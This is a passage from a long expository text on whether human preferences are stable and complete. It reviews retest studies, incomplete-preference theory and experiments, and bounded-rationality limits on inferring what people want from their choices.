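People's descriptions of themselves were much steadier here than their choices, although economists have often trusted choices with money at stake more than anything people say about themselves. Frey and colleagues also extracted a general factor, a single score for whatever the measures had in common, and its retest correlation was 0.85. The factor drew on the questionnaires and the reports of risky activities, and almost not at all on the behavioural tasks.

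Frey and colleagues cite evidence that steady questionnaire answers reflect more than a flattering story people repeat about themselves. In an analysis of impulsivity, a related trait, people's descriptions of themselves correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by people who knew them. For behavioural tasks, the figure was about 0.1.

### Poor measures and changing people

A low retest correlation can come from measurement error rather than from a change in people's preferences. If a doctor weighs a group of patients twice on a scale that is off by a random ten kilos or so each time, the two sets of readings will match poorly even if nobody's weight changes.

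Researchers can distinguish random measurement error from real changes in preference by varying the time between interviews, as Converse did. Random error lowers the correlation between answers just as much after a day as after ten years, whereas real drift lowers it more as the years pass.

Bagaïni and colleagues made the same comparison for risk. Correlations for the questionnaires were fairly high over short intervals but substantially lower over longer ones. Correlations for the behavioural tasks were low even over short intervals, and fell less. So people gradually becoming bolder or more timid is not the main reason for the tasks' poor results.

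If the trouble is only random error, repetition should cure it. When errors are independent and the underlying trait is fixed, averaging $k$ sessions raises a reliability of $r$ to

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

If random error were the only problem, averaging nine sessions would raise the tasks' retest correlation from 0.25 to 0.75. But when Frey and colleagues combined several lottery tasks into one score, its retest correlation hardly improved. The tasks also disagreed with one another more than random error can easily explain. Two tasks that measured the same fixed trait, each with a retest correlation of 0.46, should correlate with each other at about 0.46, but the average correlation between behavioural tasks was 0.08. Bagaïni and colleagues likewise found that differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed.

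Frey and colleagues suggest that people may construct a preference for each task from its instructions, format and cues. The tasks may also draw on different abilities, such as learning from experience. Retest studies cannot easily distinguish these possibilities from error, much as repeated interviews could not settle the dispute between Converse and Achen.

### Personal values

Values such as security, achievement or kindness to others are much more general than a preference between two bets. In a Dutch survey, *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, people's ratings of nine values had an average correlation of 0.53 between consecutive rounds, one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the full twelve years from 2008 to 2020.

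The correlation in people's values drops only slightly, from 0.53 after a year or so to 0.44 over twelve years, and this small drop matters more than the modest size of both figures. If measurement error explains most of the gap between 0.53 and a perfect correlation of 1, dividing 0.44 by 0.53 gives a rough corrected correlation of 0.83 over twelve years. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, since some people must have changed in the first year too. But the raw correlations make people's values look less stable than they are.

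Values also seem to become more stable with age. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, Vecchione, Spagnolo and Daniel found correlations between 0.30 and 0.56 for the same values measured over three years. The German study *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* began in 1990 with people who were 21 on average. For conservation values, which centre on security and tradition, the correlation between successive surveys rose from 0.46 at the start to 0.72 when the participants were in their forties. Even a large shock may have little effect on values. In *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, correlations between two surveys ranged from 0.71 to 0.78, and average scores barely changed. That study combined many answers into four broad scores, which probably reduced measurement error.

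Vecchione and colleagues also checked whether each person kept the same order of values, which these figures don't measure. The average correlation between a person's earlier and later profiles was 0.66, but it fell to 0.45 once they removed the pattern that most adolescents share. Some of the apparent stability was therefore agreement among adolescents that, say, kindness matters more than power.

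A stable order of values settles few choices. A woman may value security over excitement all her life and still have no fixed idea of how much salary she would give up for a safer job.

### Following one's own precedents

The psychologist Nick Chater goes further in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), arguing that people have no hidden store of beliefs and preferences for a question to reveal. In his view, the brain improvises each thought and choice, and people mistake the results for reports of what they already believed or wanted. His evidence includes the experiment with the swapped photographs, in which people fluently explained choices they had never made.

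Chater argues that people act in character because they follow their own precedents. The brain deals with a new situation by adapting what it did in earlier ones, so each choice makes similar choices more likely. The man at the café might order tea on his first visit because the barista happened to mention it. The next time, he remembers that the tea was fine and orders it again. After a year he calls himself a tea drinker, and his record of orders looks just like that of a man who preferred tea from the start.

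High retest correlations do little to undermine Chater's view. Frey and colleagues themselves suggest that people answer questions about risk by recalling typical episodes from their own lives. Those episodes stay much the same from year to year, so the answers do too, whether or not the person has a separate attitude to risk.

A better test is to change the precedent. If people are reporting a preference they already had, a false belief about their last choice should have little effect on the next one. But people who accepted a swapped photograph as their own choice became more likely to choose that face later, and the prices people asked for their time in the noise experiment stayed close to an arbitrary first price. Both results support Chater's view, at least when people care little about the choice or don't know the going rate.

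His account explains first encounters less well. Newborn babies prefer sweet tastes to bitter ones, though they have no earlier meals to imitate. The wrong pillow hurts the hotel guest's neck whatever the guest chose last time. Precedent could still explain much of what develops from such reactions, including which brand people buy and how much they pay for it.

The two accounts make similar predictions about the man's next visit to the same café, but they differ when a learner has to order for him somewhere that serves neither tea nor coffee. An underlying taste for bitter drinks could guide the order, but if he has only a precedent, his choice will depend on which past situation the new menu reminds him of.

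### Where stability is best and worst supported

The evidence of stability over time is strongest for adults' broad values, people's general descriptions of their willingness to take risks, and habits. Smoking had the highest reliability of any risky behaviour in Bagaïni and colleagues' data, at 0.91. But a person who smokes every day for ten years may have wanted to stop for nine of them, so a steady habit isn't necessarily a steady preference. Bodily likes and dislikes are probably stable too, although the evidence for this is less direct.

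Choices between gambles and other financial options are much less stable. The reliability of behavioural tasks ranged from 0.21 for insurance to 0.33 for investment. Reports of ethically risky behaviour had a reliability of only 0.18. People who judge the same pair of kidney patients twice also sometimes reverse their decision.

There is much weaker evidence that preferences stay the same across ways of asking. Different questionnaires about willingness to take risks correlated at 0.41 on average. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives 0.5 as the usual minimum for measures of the same thing. Correlations between different types of measure (questionnaires, reports of risky activities and behavioural tasks) were about 0.1 or lower. If one adviser gave a client a questionnaire and a colleague gave the same client a lottery task, each could get a similar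 answer next year, but they could still recommend different investments.

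## Can a person have no ranking between two options?

If a questionnaire and a lottery task lead two advisers to recommend different investments, one method may have produced the wrong ranking, or the client may have no ranking of those investments. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, take the second view of preference reversals. They count an attraction to one option as a preference only if it lasts a reasonable time and survives irrelevant changes in presentation. By that standard, anyone whose answer changes with the method of asking has incomplete preferences.

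This settles the question partly by definition. A person could also understand both options well and still have no ranking, neither preferring one nor finding them equally good. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose theory of utility assumed complete preferences, conceded that it might be more realistic to allow for such cases.

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version of utility theory in which a person can have no ranking between two options. He thought that other axioms of utility theory also described real people inaccurately, but he could accept them as standards for how people ought to choose. He wrote of completeness that "we find it hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

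### A raise that settles nothing

A woman has two job offers, one from a charity (job A) and one from a bank (job B). The charity's work means more to her, but the bank pays better. After a week of thought she prefers neither. She might be indifferent, in which case she could toss a coin and lose nothing. To find out whether she is, a friend asks her to imagine that the charity offers slightly more pay (job A+).

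If the two jobs were equally good for her, the raise would settle the matter, just as someone who is indifferent between two twenty-dollar notes will take whichever one comes with an extra coin. But she is as torn as before. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument:

1. She prefers neither A nor B.
2. She prefers A+ to A.
3. She does not prefer A+ to B.
4. If she were indifferent between A and B, then by transitivity she would prefer A+ to B, because she prefers A+ to A.
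5. So she is not indifferent between A and B, and since she prefers neither, she has no ranking of them.

Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) treats this pattern as the mark of options that cannot be ranked. Ruth Chang agrees that the jobs are not equally good but thinks they can still be compared. In her view, two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. The woman's preferences are incomplete on either view, because she neither prefers one job nor is indifferent between them.

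Step 4 relies on transitivity, which can fail for differences too small to notice, as in the row of coffees where each cup has one more grain of sugar than the last. The raise therefore has to be large enough for her to notice and care about. A critic could still insist that she is indifferent and deny that her preferences are transitive, but then no utility function could represent them, because that requires transitivity as well as completeness.

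The argument may also help distinguish indifference from having no ranking. Suppose two café customers both toss a coin to choose between tea and coffee, one because he is indifferent and the other because he has no ranking. If the tea comes with a free biscuit, the indifferent customer should choose tea every time. The other might still toss a coin, even if he likes the biscuit.

### One person with several utilities

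Because the woman's preferences are incomplete, no single utility function can represent them. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that a set of utility functions can. They kept the other standard axioms of expected utility and added a technical condition on the range of prizes. The person then considers X at least as good as Y exactly when every function $u$ in the set $\mathcal{U}$ gives X at least as high an expected utility:

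$$X \succsim Y \iff E[u(X)] \ge E[u(Y)] \ \text{ for every } u \in \mathcal{U}$$

If some functions favour X and others favour Y, the person has no ranking of the two.

Suppose the woman scores each job out of ten for pay and for meaning. The charity's offer is A = (4, 8), the bank's is B = (8, 4), and the charity's improved offer is A+ = (4.5, 8). If pay has weight $w$ and meaning has weight $1-w$, the utilities are

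$$U_w(A) = 8 - 4w, \qquad U_w(A^+) = 8 - 3.5w, \qquad U_w(B) = 4 + 4w$$

She is sure that pay deserves a weight between 0.3 and 0.7, but no weight in that range seems more correct to her than any other.

| Weight on pay | A (charity) | A+ (charity with raise) | B (bank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.8 | 6.95 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.25 | 6.0 |
| 0.7 | 5.2 | 5.55 | 6.8 |

A+ scores higher than A at every weight, so she prefers A+ to A. But A beats B only when the weight on pay is below 0.5, and A+ beats B only when it is below about 0.53. Her weights still fall on both sides of the new crossing point. The charity's pay score would have to rise from 4 to about 6.3 before it beat the bank at every one of her weights. If she had used a single weight of 0.5, A and B would tie at 6, and any raise would break the tie.

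The range can change. If she decides next month that pay deserves a weight of no more than 0.45, she will prefer the charity. The economist Amartya Sen called incompleteness tentative when it comes from limited information and assertive when it comes from an unresolved conflict of values, but the set of utilities looks the same in both cases.

A person can also lack a ranking because her beliefs are imprecise. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, give the example of someone who can't choose between two insurance policies. Medical information might help her if she has no firm estimate of her chance of falling ill, but not if she doesn't know how much risk she is willing to bear. Economists represent imprecise beliefs with a set of probabilities, just as they represent imprecise tastes with a set of utilities.

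### Letting people put off the choice

Ordinary experiments require people to pick an option, which hides cases where they have no ranking. Researchers looking for these cases therefore have to give people a way to avoid choosing.

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, let people postpone choices between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely prizes. People could commit to one option immediately or return a week later to choose. Those who committed early received a small bonus, so anyone who was indifferent had a reason to commit. Enough people postponed anyway for Danan and Ziegelmeyer to conclude that preferences were significantly incomplete. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, reports that the degree of incompleteness was about the same for safer and riskier lotteries.

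Cettolin and Riedl (2015) point out in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* that the conclusion requires an assumption about why people postpone. Someone might have a ranking today and still want to keep their options open, in case they need the money more next week.

In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues used real goods, showing people 26 menus of two to five headsets that cost about the same but differed in brand and features. They required 128 people to choose from every menu. Another 154 could answer "I'm not choosing now", but had to choose at the end if that menu came up in the final draw. One person in four won a headset, and winners who had deferred on the drawn menu lost £1 or 50p of their starting money.

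About 35% of the people who could defer did so at least once, and this group deferred on nearly half of the menus. A model of incomplete preferences, in which people choose a headset if it beats all the others and defer if none does, fitted 81% of the group better than a model of a complete ranking, although it fitted only 30% perfectly.

Forcing people to choose also seemed to make them less consistent. Of the people who had to choose every time, 57% never contradicted themselves, compared with 71% of those who could defer. But people who defer make fewer choices, so they have fewer chances to contradict themselves. After Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by comparing people with simulated random choosers, the gap fell from 14 percentage points to about 4. Stronger evidence comes from a personality questionnaire that measured how decisive people were. Among people who had to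 choose, 70% of the most decisive third were fully consistent, compared with 47% of the most indecisive third. Among people who could defer, the most indecisive third were slightly more consistent, at 78% compared with 72% of the most decisive third.

People can defer a choice without being torn between two options. In the first experiment, 58 people deferred even when the menu contained only one headset. The researchers left them out of the analysis because it was unclear what their other deferrals meant.

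### Letting a coin decide, or saying "I don't know"

Cettolin and Riedl let people leave the choice to chance. In each of 21 rows, people chose whether to draw a ball from Urn A or Urn B, and a ball of their own colour paid €15. The number of winning balls in Urn A was known and fell by five from row to row, from 100 to none. Urn B held 100 balls in a mix known only to the colleague who had filled it. People could also tick a box to say they were indifferent, and a fair random device would then pick the urn.

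Someone who estimates the chance of winning from Urn B at 42% should take Urn A in every row where its chance is higher and Urn B in every row where it is lower. With any single estimate, a person should use the random device in one row at most. But 48% of the 35 people in the analysis used it in two or more. (Cettolin and Riedl had excluded another 20 for plainly bad choices, such as passing up a certain win.)

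Two variations make carelessness an unlikely explanation. When a sure payment of €7.50 replaced Urn B, 90% of people used the device at most once. When Urn B's prize rose to €20, people shifted their use of the device to rows where Urn A had a higher chance of winning, as expected if they had a range of estimates for Urn B. For example, someone who puts Urn B's chance anywhere between 33% and 47% cannot rank the urns when Urn A's chance is between 35% and 45%. With the larger prize, they cannot rank the urns when Urn A's chance is between 45% and 60%.

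But some people may like randomizing for its own sake, perhaps as a hedge. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, added an experiment to distinguish these people from those who lacked a ranking. Of the participants who used the random device more than once, about half would never pay a small sum for it, as one would expect of people who could not decide. About a third always paid. Incomplete preferences would then explain the behaviour of perhaps a quarter of all participants, instead of half. In this experiment, too, participants had clear tastes, since everyone would rather have €15 than nothing, but they lacked a firm belief about an urn.

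Agranov and Ortoleva found in *Ranges of Randomization* that people also want to randomize over wide ranges when they know the odds. But they acknowledge that some theories with complete preferences predict this too.

Nielsen and Rigotti asked 639 people recruited online to compare gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 for anything else. People could rank one gamble higher, rank the two the same, or say they did not know how they ranked them. People had a reason not to guess, because an algorithm ignored every "I don't know", estimated each person's tastes from their other answers, and used the estimate to pick a gamble for them.

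Thirty-nine percent of people said "I don't know" at least once, but these answers made up only about 3% of all comparisons. The people who gave them did so an average of 3.3 times in 50 comparisons. People also seemed to distinguish not knowing from indifference. When the two gambles were identical, 93% ranked them the same and under 1% said they did not know. People tended to call gambles equal when the payoffs were similar, and to say they did not know when the payoffs were far apart.

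The experiment also included a test similar to the small-improvement test. Someone who cannot rank a gamble against a reference gamble should not prefer the reference to a version of the first gamble that pays more whatever happens. When people who had answered "I don't know" did express a preference in this test, 87% of their answers were consistent with this rule. The figure was 89% when they had originally called the gambles equal. The result therefore shows that people took their answers seriously, but not that "I don't know" meant more than "about the same".

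These gambles were simple, and most people could rank most pairs. When Nielsen and Rigotti hid some payoffs and wrote others as long sums, 76% of a new group said "I don't know" at least once. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), people chose among options without risk and could pick several from the same menu. Models that assume stable preferences but allow ties or missing rankings explained the choices of nearly 60% of participants well.

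### Unknown, vague or noisy rankings

The woman with two job offers may have a ranking that she does not know. She has never worked at a bank, and a year there might show her clearly which job she prefers. This would also explain why the raise doesn't help her decide. If the bank job might be much better or much worse than she imagines, half a point of pay at the charity matters little. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) similarly interpret a set of utilities as a person's lack of confidence in her own tastes, perhaps because she has not had time to think them through.

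Researchers can test this explanation by supplying the missing information. Nielsen and Rigotti told about 300 new people the exact probability behind each gamble, and 37% still said "I don't know" at least once. People deferred about equally often in both headset experiments, although only the first let them learn more before their final choice, by trying the headsets on. So missing facts about the options don't explain much of the behaviour.

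People may still not have known their own tastes. Those who had to choose a headset from every menu became more consistent as they went along, although nobody told them anything new. They may have been discovering a ranking they already had or forming one.

Chang replies with cases where there seems to be nothing left to discover. Someone who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea may find that neither tastes better, and may still find this when the tea is made slightly more fragrant. They have tried both drinks and are judging only the taste. This is convincing for drinks, but when people can't rank two careers, ignorance remains a plausible explanation because they can't sample careers side by side.

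The philosopher John Broome suggests that "better than" may instead be vague, as "bald" is. A man who loses his hair one strand at a time goes from clearly not bald to clearly bald, but for a stretch in between, neither description is definitely true. Likewise, if the charity slowly raises its pay, its offer will eventually be clearly better than the bank's, but no particular pound will make it so. A small raise in the middle of the vague stretch leaves the comparison vague.

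A common way to analyse vague words is to consider every reasonable way of making them precise. For the two jobs, these could be the weights from 0.3 to 0.7. Each weight gives a complete ranking, but the rankings differ. Someone who thinks the jobs are incomparable will say the bank job is not better than the charity job, while someone who thinks "better" is vague will say there is no definite answer to whether it is. Both can use the same set of utilities, so it is hard to think of a choice that would show which of them was right.

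Noise is a more serious rival for anyone who works with records of choices. Under the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, someone who finds A and B equally good chooses each half the time. If an improvement raises A's utility by 0.2, the probability of choosing it becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(-0.2)} \approx 55\%$$

A researcher would need nearly 800 repeated choices for an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual level of statistical significance. So someone who still seems torn after a small improvement may have a complete ranking but choose unreliably.

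The model also predicts that the person will choose A+ over A only 55% of the time, although A+ is the same job with more pay. Hardly anyone would find that choice difficult. When one of Nielsen and Rigotti's gambles paid more than the other whatever happened, people ranked it higher 89% of the time.

A different kind of noise avoids the problem. Suppose the woman draws a random weight on pay between 0.3 and 0.7 each time she chooses, then picks the job with the higher score. She chooses A+ over A every time, A over B half the time, and A+ over B 58% of the time. But a woman with no ranking who goes by whichever weight comes to mind would make the same choices, so no one could distinguish the two women by their forced choices between these jobs, however many were recorded.

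Nielsen and Rigotti faced this difficulty because everyone in their experiment compared the same gambles twice, once in a free round where they could say "I don't know" and once in a forced round where they had to choose. The order of the rounds varied between people. When people stated a preference in the free round, they chose the other gamble in the forced round 14% of the time. These reversals were most common for the pairs that other people said they could not rank, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 in the two sets of gambles. If each reversal reflects a missing ranking, 98% of people have incomplete preferences. But Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that random choice could also cause the reversals, and a pair that is hard to judge should produce more errors and more "I don't know" answers.

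Other researchers disagree about how much noise explains. Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* compared three explanations for why people mix options and found that random choice was the main one, while incomplete preferences accounted for only a small share. *Difficult Decisions*, by Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), identified the choices under uncertainty that broad classes of complete preferences would allow. When people's choices violated expected utility, those choices often fell outside these limits too, which suggests that some people could not rank the options.

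If people's choices were merely noisy, they would also have little reason to pay to defer a choice, as many did in the headset experiments. Some people therefore probably have no ranking between some pairs of options, but the 98% figure is much too high to accept as stated.

### Trading down

Even if people lack some rankings, it might be irrational to lack them. The main argument for this is a money pump, like the one for the person who kept paying to swap tea, coffee and cocoa. Suppose the woman holds the charity's improved offer, A+, and a recruiter proposes to swap it for the bank job. She has no ranking of the two, so she may accept. The recruiter then proposes to swap the bank job for the charity's original offer, A. She has no ranking of those either, so she may accept again. She would then have A, although she prefers A+ and could have kept it.

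With her range of weights, the losses can get much worse. At a weight of 0.3, even an unpaid job at the charity scores 5.6 and the bank job scores 5.2, so she has no ranking of those two. The recruiter can move her from the charity to the bank and back nine times, cutting her pay by half a point each time, until she works at the charity for no pay.

But the woman's preferences only permit these swaps, so she can refuse any of the recruiter's proposals without going against them. The person with circular tastes in drinks prefers the new drink at every step, so refusing a cheap swap would go against their preferences.

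Defenders of incomplete preferences therefore propose a rule that a person should never choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up A+ for the bank job, the woman refuses A, because A is worse than A+. She can still accept A+. The rule never makes her refuse an improvement on her current job. If she has followed the rule so far and prefers a new offer to her current job, the offer cannot be worse than anything she has turned down. If it were, her current job would be worse still, and she would not have accepted it.

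The rule requires her to remember what she has turned down, and it makes her choices depend on her past. Another woman with the same preferences who started with the bank job could accept A freely, since she never gave up A+. Critics find this odd, because both women face the same two jobs and the same future. Defenders reply that the first woman's preferences don't settle the choice between the bank job and A, so she can base it on her past without acting against them. But to an observer who saw only her refusal of A, she would appear to prefer the bank job.

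## What can people with limited time and memory work out about what they want?

The woman with two job offers had a week to compare them. Most decisions involve more options and less time, and someone with settled values can still fail to act on them. They may miss the best of many options, be unable to work out which of two options serves them better, or not know how much they would like something they have never tried. An observer could mistake any of these problems for a missing or unstable preference.

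### A billion shopping baskets

A customer who can take or leave each of thirty goods has 2³⁰ possible baskets, more than a billion. Judging one basket per second would take 34 years. Finding the most valuable basket within a budget is what computer scientists call a knapsack problem. A computer can handle thirty goods, but nobody knows a method that stays fast for every such problem as the number of goods grows. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that many everyday decisions are this hard to solve perfectly, so it is implausible that people always choose the best option.

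People may still have preferences between baskets. If a basket's value is the sum of the values of its goods, thirty numbers are enough to rank all billion baskets, and the customer can compare any two by adding.

Suppose she has £10 to spend. A cake costs £6 and is worth 12 to her, while some cheese and a jar of olives cost £5 each and are worth 9 each. She starts with whatever gives the most value per pound, which is the cake, and then can't afford anything else. Her basket is worth 12, when she could have had one worth 18. A learner that assumed she had found her best basket would infer that she prefers the cake to the cheese and olives together, although she would have said the opposite if asked to compare them.

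A basket's value isn't always the sum of the values of its goods, since cheese may be worth more with bread. With thirty goods, a shopper needs thirty numbers if the values simply add up, and 465 if each pair of goods can also change the total. If each basket could have a value unrelated to its contents, she would need over a billion numbers, far more than anyone could remember. She can therefore plausibly have a complete ranking of the baskets only if a much shorter rule produces it.

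A preference can be easy to state but hard to apply, even when there are only two options to compare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who prefers road networks on which a travelling salesperson could complete a round of visits for less than a certain cost. A person could sincerely hold that preference, but checking whether a large network meets the condition might require solving a notoriously difficult route-planning problem.

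### Losing at Go

In March 2016, Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, lost a match 4–1 to AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind. Some of his own moves contributed to the loss. The Christian Science Monitor's *In big win for AI, Google computer AlphaGo defeats legendary Go player* mentions that he overextended himself early in the first game.

Nobody concluded that Lee Sedol wanted to lose his Go match against AlphaGo. He told reporters afterwards that he had never thought he would lose. According to DeepMind's *Challenge Match*, even after he had lost the match, he asked to play Black in the fifth game because he had won as White and wanted to prove that he could win as Black too.

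Lee preferred winning to losing, but to rank two moves he had to calculate what each would lead to, which no human can do completely. He could therefore misjudge which move was better for him. A borrower who wants the cheaper of two mortgages faces a milder version of the same problem.

A learner that ignores this can badly misjudge what someone wants. Suppose Lee picks the losing move in three positions where the only other move wins, and the learner uses the Boltzmann model with a utility gap of 1 and $\beta = 3$. Under that model, someone who wants to win picks the losing move about 5% of the time, and someone who wants to lose picks it about 95% of the time. Each losing move therefore multiplies the odds that Lee wants to lose by about 20. A learner that started with a 99.9% probability that Lee wanted to win would end with only 11%.

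Lee's many good moves would raise that figure again. But the learner wrongly assumed that Lee could see which moves would win. It could avoid this mistake by modelling how far ahead people plan. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell mentions an extension to imperfect choosers, which allows for such models.

### A fruit nobody has tasted for you

Durian is a fruit that some people love and others can't bear to smell. A traveller who has never tried it has to choose between a durian and a mango. She has only two options to compare and nothing difficult to calculate, but she doesn't know how she will react to the durian. If her senses already determine that reaction, she has an uncertain preference.

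Suppose a mango is always worth 6 to her. She thinks there is a 40% chance that a durian would be worth 10 and a 60% chance that it would be worth nothing, for an average of 4. If she is buying fruit only once, she should take the mango, even if she would have loved the durian.

If she is staying for thirty days and eats one fruit a day, she should start with the durian. Eating mangoes every day would give her 180. Trying durian on the first day and then sticking with whichever fruit she likes better would give her about 224 on average, assuming one taste is enough to tell. So the same tastes and beliefs lead her to buy a mango on a short trip and a durian at the start of a long one, and a learner can't infer from either purchase whether she likes durian.

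Blume and colleagues treat this discovery as a second kind of learning, alongside learning about the outside world. Their model starts with every complete ranking that fits the comparisons a person has already made, and each new comparison rules some of them out. The traveller begins with one ranking that puts durian first and one that puts mango first, and a bite eliminates one. The mathematics would be the same if the bite had created her preference, for example because her hosts were praising the fruit as she ate it, so we can't use the model to find out whether she had a preference before she tasted the fruit.

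### Stopping at good enough

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that people often satisfice, which means they set a standard and take the first option that meets it rather than look for the best one.

A tenant scores flats from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and takes the first flat that scores at least 80. On average, she will view five flats and take one that scores about 90. If she viewed a hundred flats and could still have any of them, the best would score about 99, but she would make ninety-five more visits to gain nine points.

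Her choice depends on the order in which she sees the flats. If a flat that scores 85 comes before one that scores 95, she takes the 85, and if they come the other way round, she takes the 95. Someone who saw only the two decisions would think she had changed her mind, although she scored both flats the same way each time. (She would also never learn about the flats she didn't visit, which raises a separate problem for anyone interpreting her choice.)

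Satisficing can be the best policy for someone whose time is valuable. If each viewing takes time and effort that the tenant values at 2 points, 80 is the right standard. The next flat has a 20% chance of scoring above 80, and if it does, it will beat 80 by 10 points on average. Another viewing therefore gains her an average of 2 points over a flat that scores 80, which is equal to the value of the time and effort it takes.

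Researchers call this kind of analysis resource rationality. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe it as maximizing expected utility while accounting for the resources computation uses and the limits of the mind. They see it as a way past an old trade-off between generality and accuracy. The theory that people simply maximize utility applies everywhere but makes false predictions, while a list of known biases fits particular experiments but gives little guidance about new situations. Resource rationality is supposed to predict which shortcuts people will take in situations nobody has studied. For example, habits make sense when planning takes time.

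Researchers who can freely choose how much weight to give time and effort can make almost any behaviour look rational. A tenant who accepts any flat above 60 is also doing the best she can if the time and effort of each viewing are equivalent to losing 8 points. But she may instead find viewings easy and have set her standard too low. To tell the difference, researchers need a separate measure of how burdensome she finds viewings.

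### Plans instead of lists of outcomes

Standard decision theory makes another demand on memory. It describes each option by its outcome in every possible state of the world, as if the person had a list of all the states and outcomes. Few people have such a list when they decide whether to buy shares.

Blume and colleagues developed constructive decision theory, which doesn't require a list of every possible state of the world in advance. In their theory, people choose among actions described in their own words, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM", and can combine actions into plans using yes-or-no tests. One plan might be to buy IBM if the broker recommends it and Google otherwise. Thirty tests would have over a billion possible combinations of answers, but the person doesn't need to go through them.

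The theory does require some consistency. Suppose a café customer considers two plans. Under the first he drinks tea if it rains and coffee if it doesn't, and under the second he does the reverse. If he prefers always having tea to following the first plan, he must like tea better than coffee on dry days. So he should find the second plan, which gives him tea on dry days, at least as good as always having coffee.

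Blume and colleagues prove that if a person's preferences meet a general version of this condition, a theorist can construct states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities that fit those preferences, without the person ever having to think about them. The person may also leave some options uncompared because they ran out of time, found the calculation too much work or had an incomplete list of options. The theorist then needs a set of probability distributions or utility functions instead of just one.

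Constructive decision theory can also represent people who respond to wording. Blume and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One group read how many patients out of 100 would be alive after the treatment, after a year and after five years, and 18% preferred radiation. Another group read the same figures as numbers of deaths, and 44% preferred it. The theory treats "90 of 100 people live" and "10 of 100 people die" as separate tests, so a person who doesn't connect them can prefer one treatment under the first description and another under the second without breaking the theory's rules.

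This would mean that the wording causes an error in reasoning without changing what people value. But most adults can work out that if 90 out of 100 patients live, 10 die. The experiment doesn't show that participants missed this. They might have understood both descriptions and still reacted more strongly to the word "die". The explanation is more convincing for another result that Blume and colleagues cite, in which people offered to pay more for insurance that covered hospital stays for "any disease or accident" than for insurance that covered them for "any reason". The second policy covers everything the first does, but this is easy to overlook when reading only one of them.

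Some utility function can fit a person who treats the two descriptions as different, but knowing this would help a learner little. The learner would still have to decide which treatment to recommend, and the function ranks a different one highest under each description.

### Why close choices take longer

Ho and Griffiths mention a prominent theory that people decide by accumulating evidence for each option until they have enough to choose. In the simplest version, a person choosing between tea and coffee keeps a running total that starts at zero. Reasons for tea raise the total and reasons for coffee lower it, with random variation in which reasons come to mind. The person orders tea if the total reaches $+a$ first and coffee if it reaches $-a$ first.

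If the total drifts towards the better option at an average speed $v$, with random variation of size $s$, the probability of choosing the better option and the average time taken are

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-2va/s^2)}, \qquad T = \frac{a}{v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{va}{s^2}\right)$$

If the drift is proportional to the utility gap, the first formula is the two-option Boltzmann model again, so the theory gives one possible reason why people would choose as that model predicts. The figures below use $a = s = 1$ and a drift of half the utility gap, which matches $\beta = 1$. When the two options have equal utility, a choice takes 1 unit of time on average.

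| Utility gap | Chooses the better option | Two separate choices disagree | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 4% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 73% | 39% | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 50% | 1.00 |

As the options get closer in value, the person takes longer and contradicts themselves more often, even though their utilities never change. Response times therefore contain information about how strong a preference is, and some learners use it.

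How often people contradict themselves also depends on how careful they are. If two options differ in utility by 1, someone who waits for twice as much evidence chooses the better one 88% of the time instead of 73%, but takes more than three times as long. A hurried customer could look much less certain about tea than a patient one with the same tastes.

Ho and Griffiths note that researchers still disagree about how the brain might do this. The theory also doesn't specify where the evidence comes from. If the wording of a question affects which reasons people recall first, as Johnson and colleagues found with the mugs, then it also affects the drift, and rewording the question could push the same person towards a different drink.

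### Asking people how sure they are

Experimenters can also ask people whether they trust their own answers. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, did this in online experiments with more than 3,000 participants. In one experiment, people saw lotteries that had a 1% to 99% chance of paying between $15 and $25, and otherwise paid nothing. For each lottery, they stated the guaranteed payment they considered equally good, then said how certain they were that they actually valued the lottery within 50 cents of that amount. Enke and Graeber call the remaining doubt cognitive uncertainty, so someone who was 70% certain had a cognitive uncertainty of 30%.

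People reported some doubt about more than 80% of their decisions involving risk and more than 90% of their estimates of probabilities from evidence. The amount of doubt a person reported was fairly consistent, with a correlation of about 0.7 across repeated decisions in the same kind of task. People who reported more doubt also varied more when they faced the same problem again, which suggests that they were noticing real noise in their answers.

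Doubt also went with a well-known bias. When people price lotteries, they tend to act as if small chances were larger than they are and large chances were smaller. Enke and Graeber explain this with a model in which a person starts from a middling answer and moves only part of the way towards the one that would suit them best:

$$\text{average answer} = \lambda \times \text{best answer} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{starting point}$$

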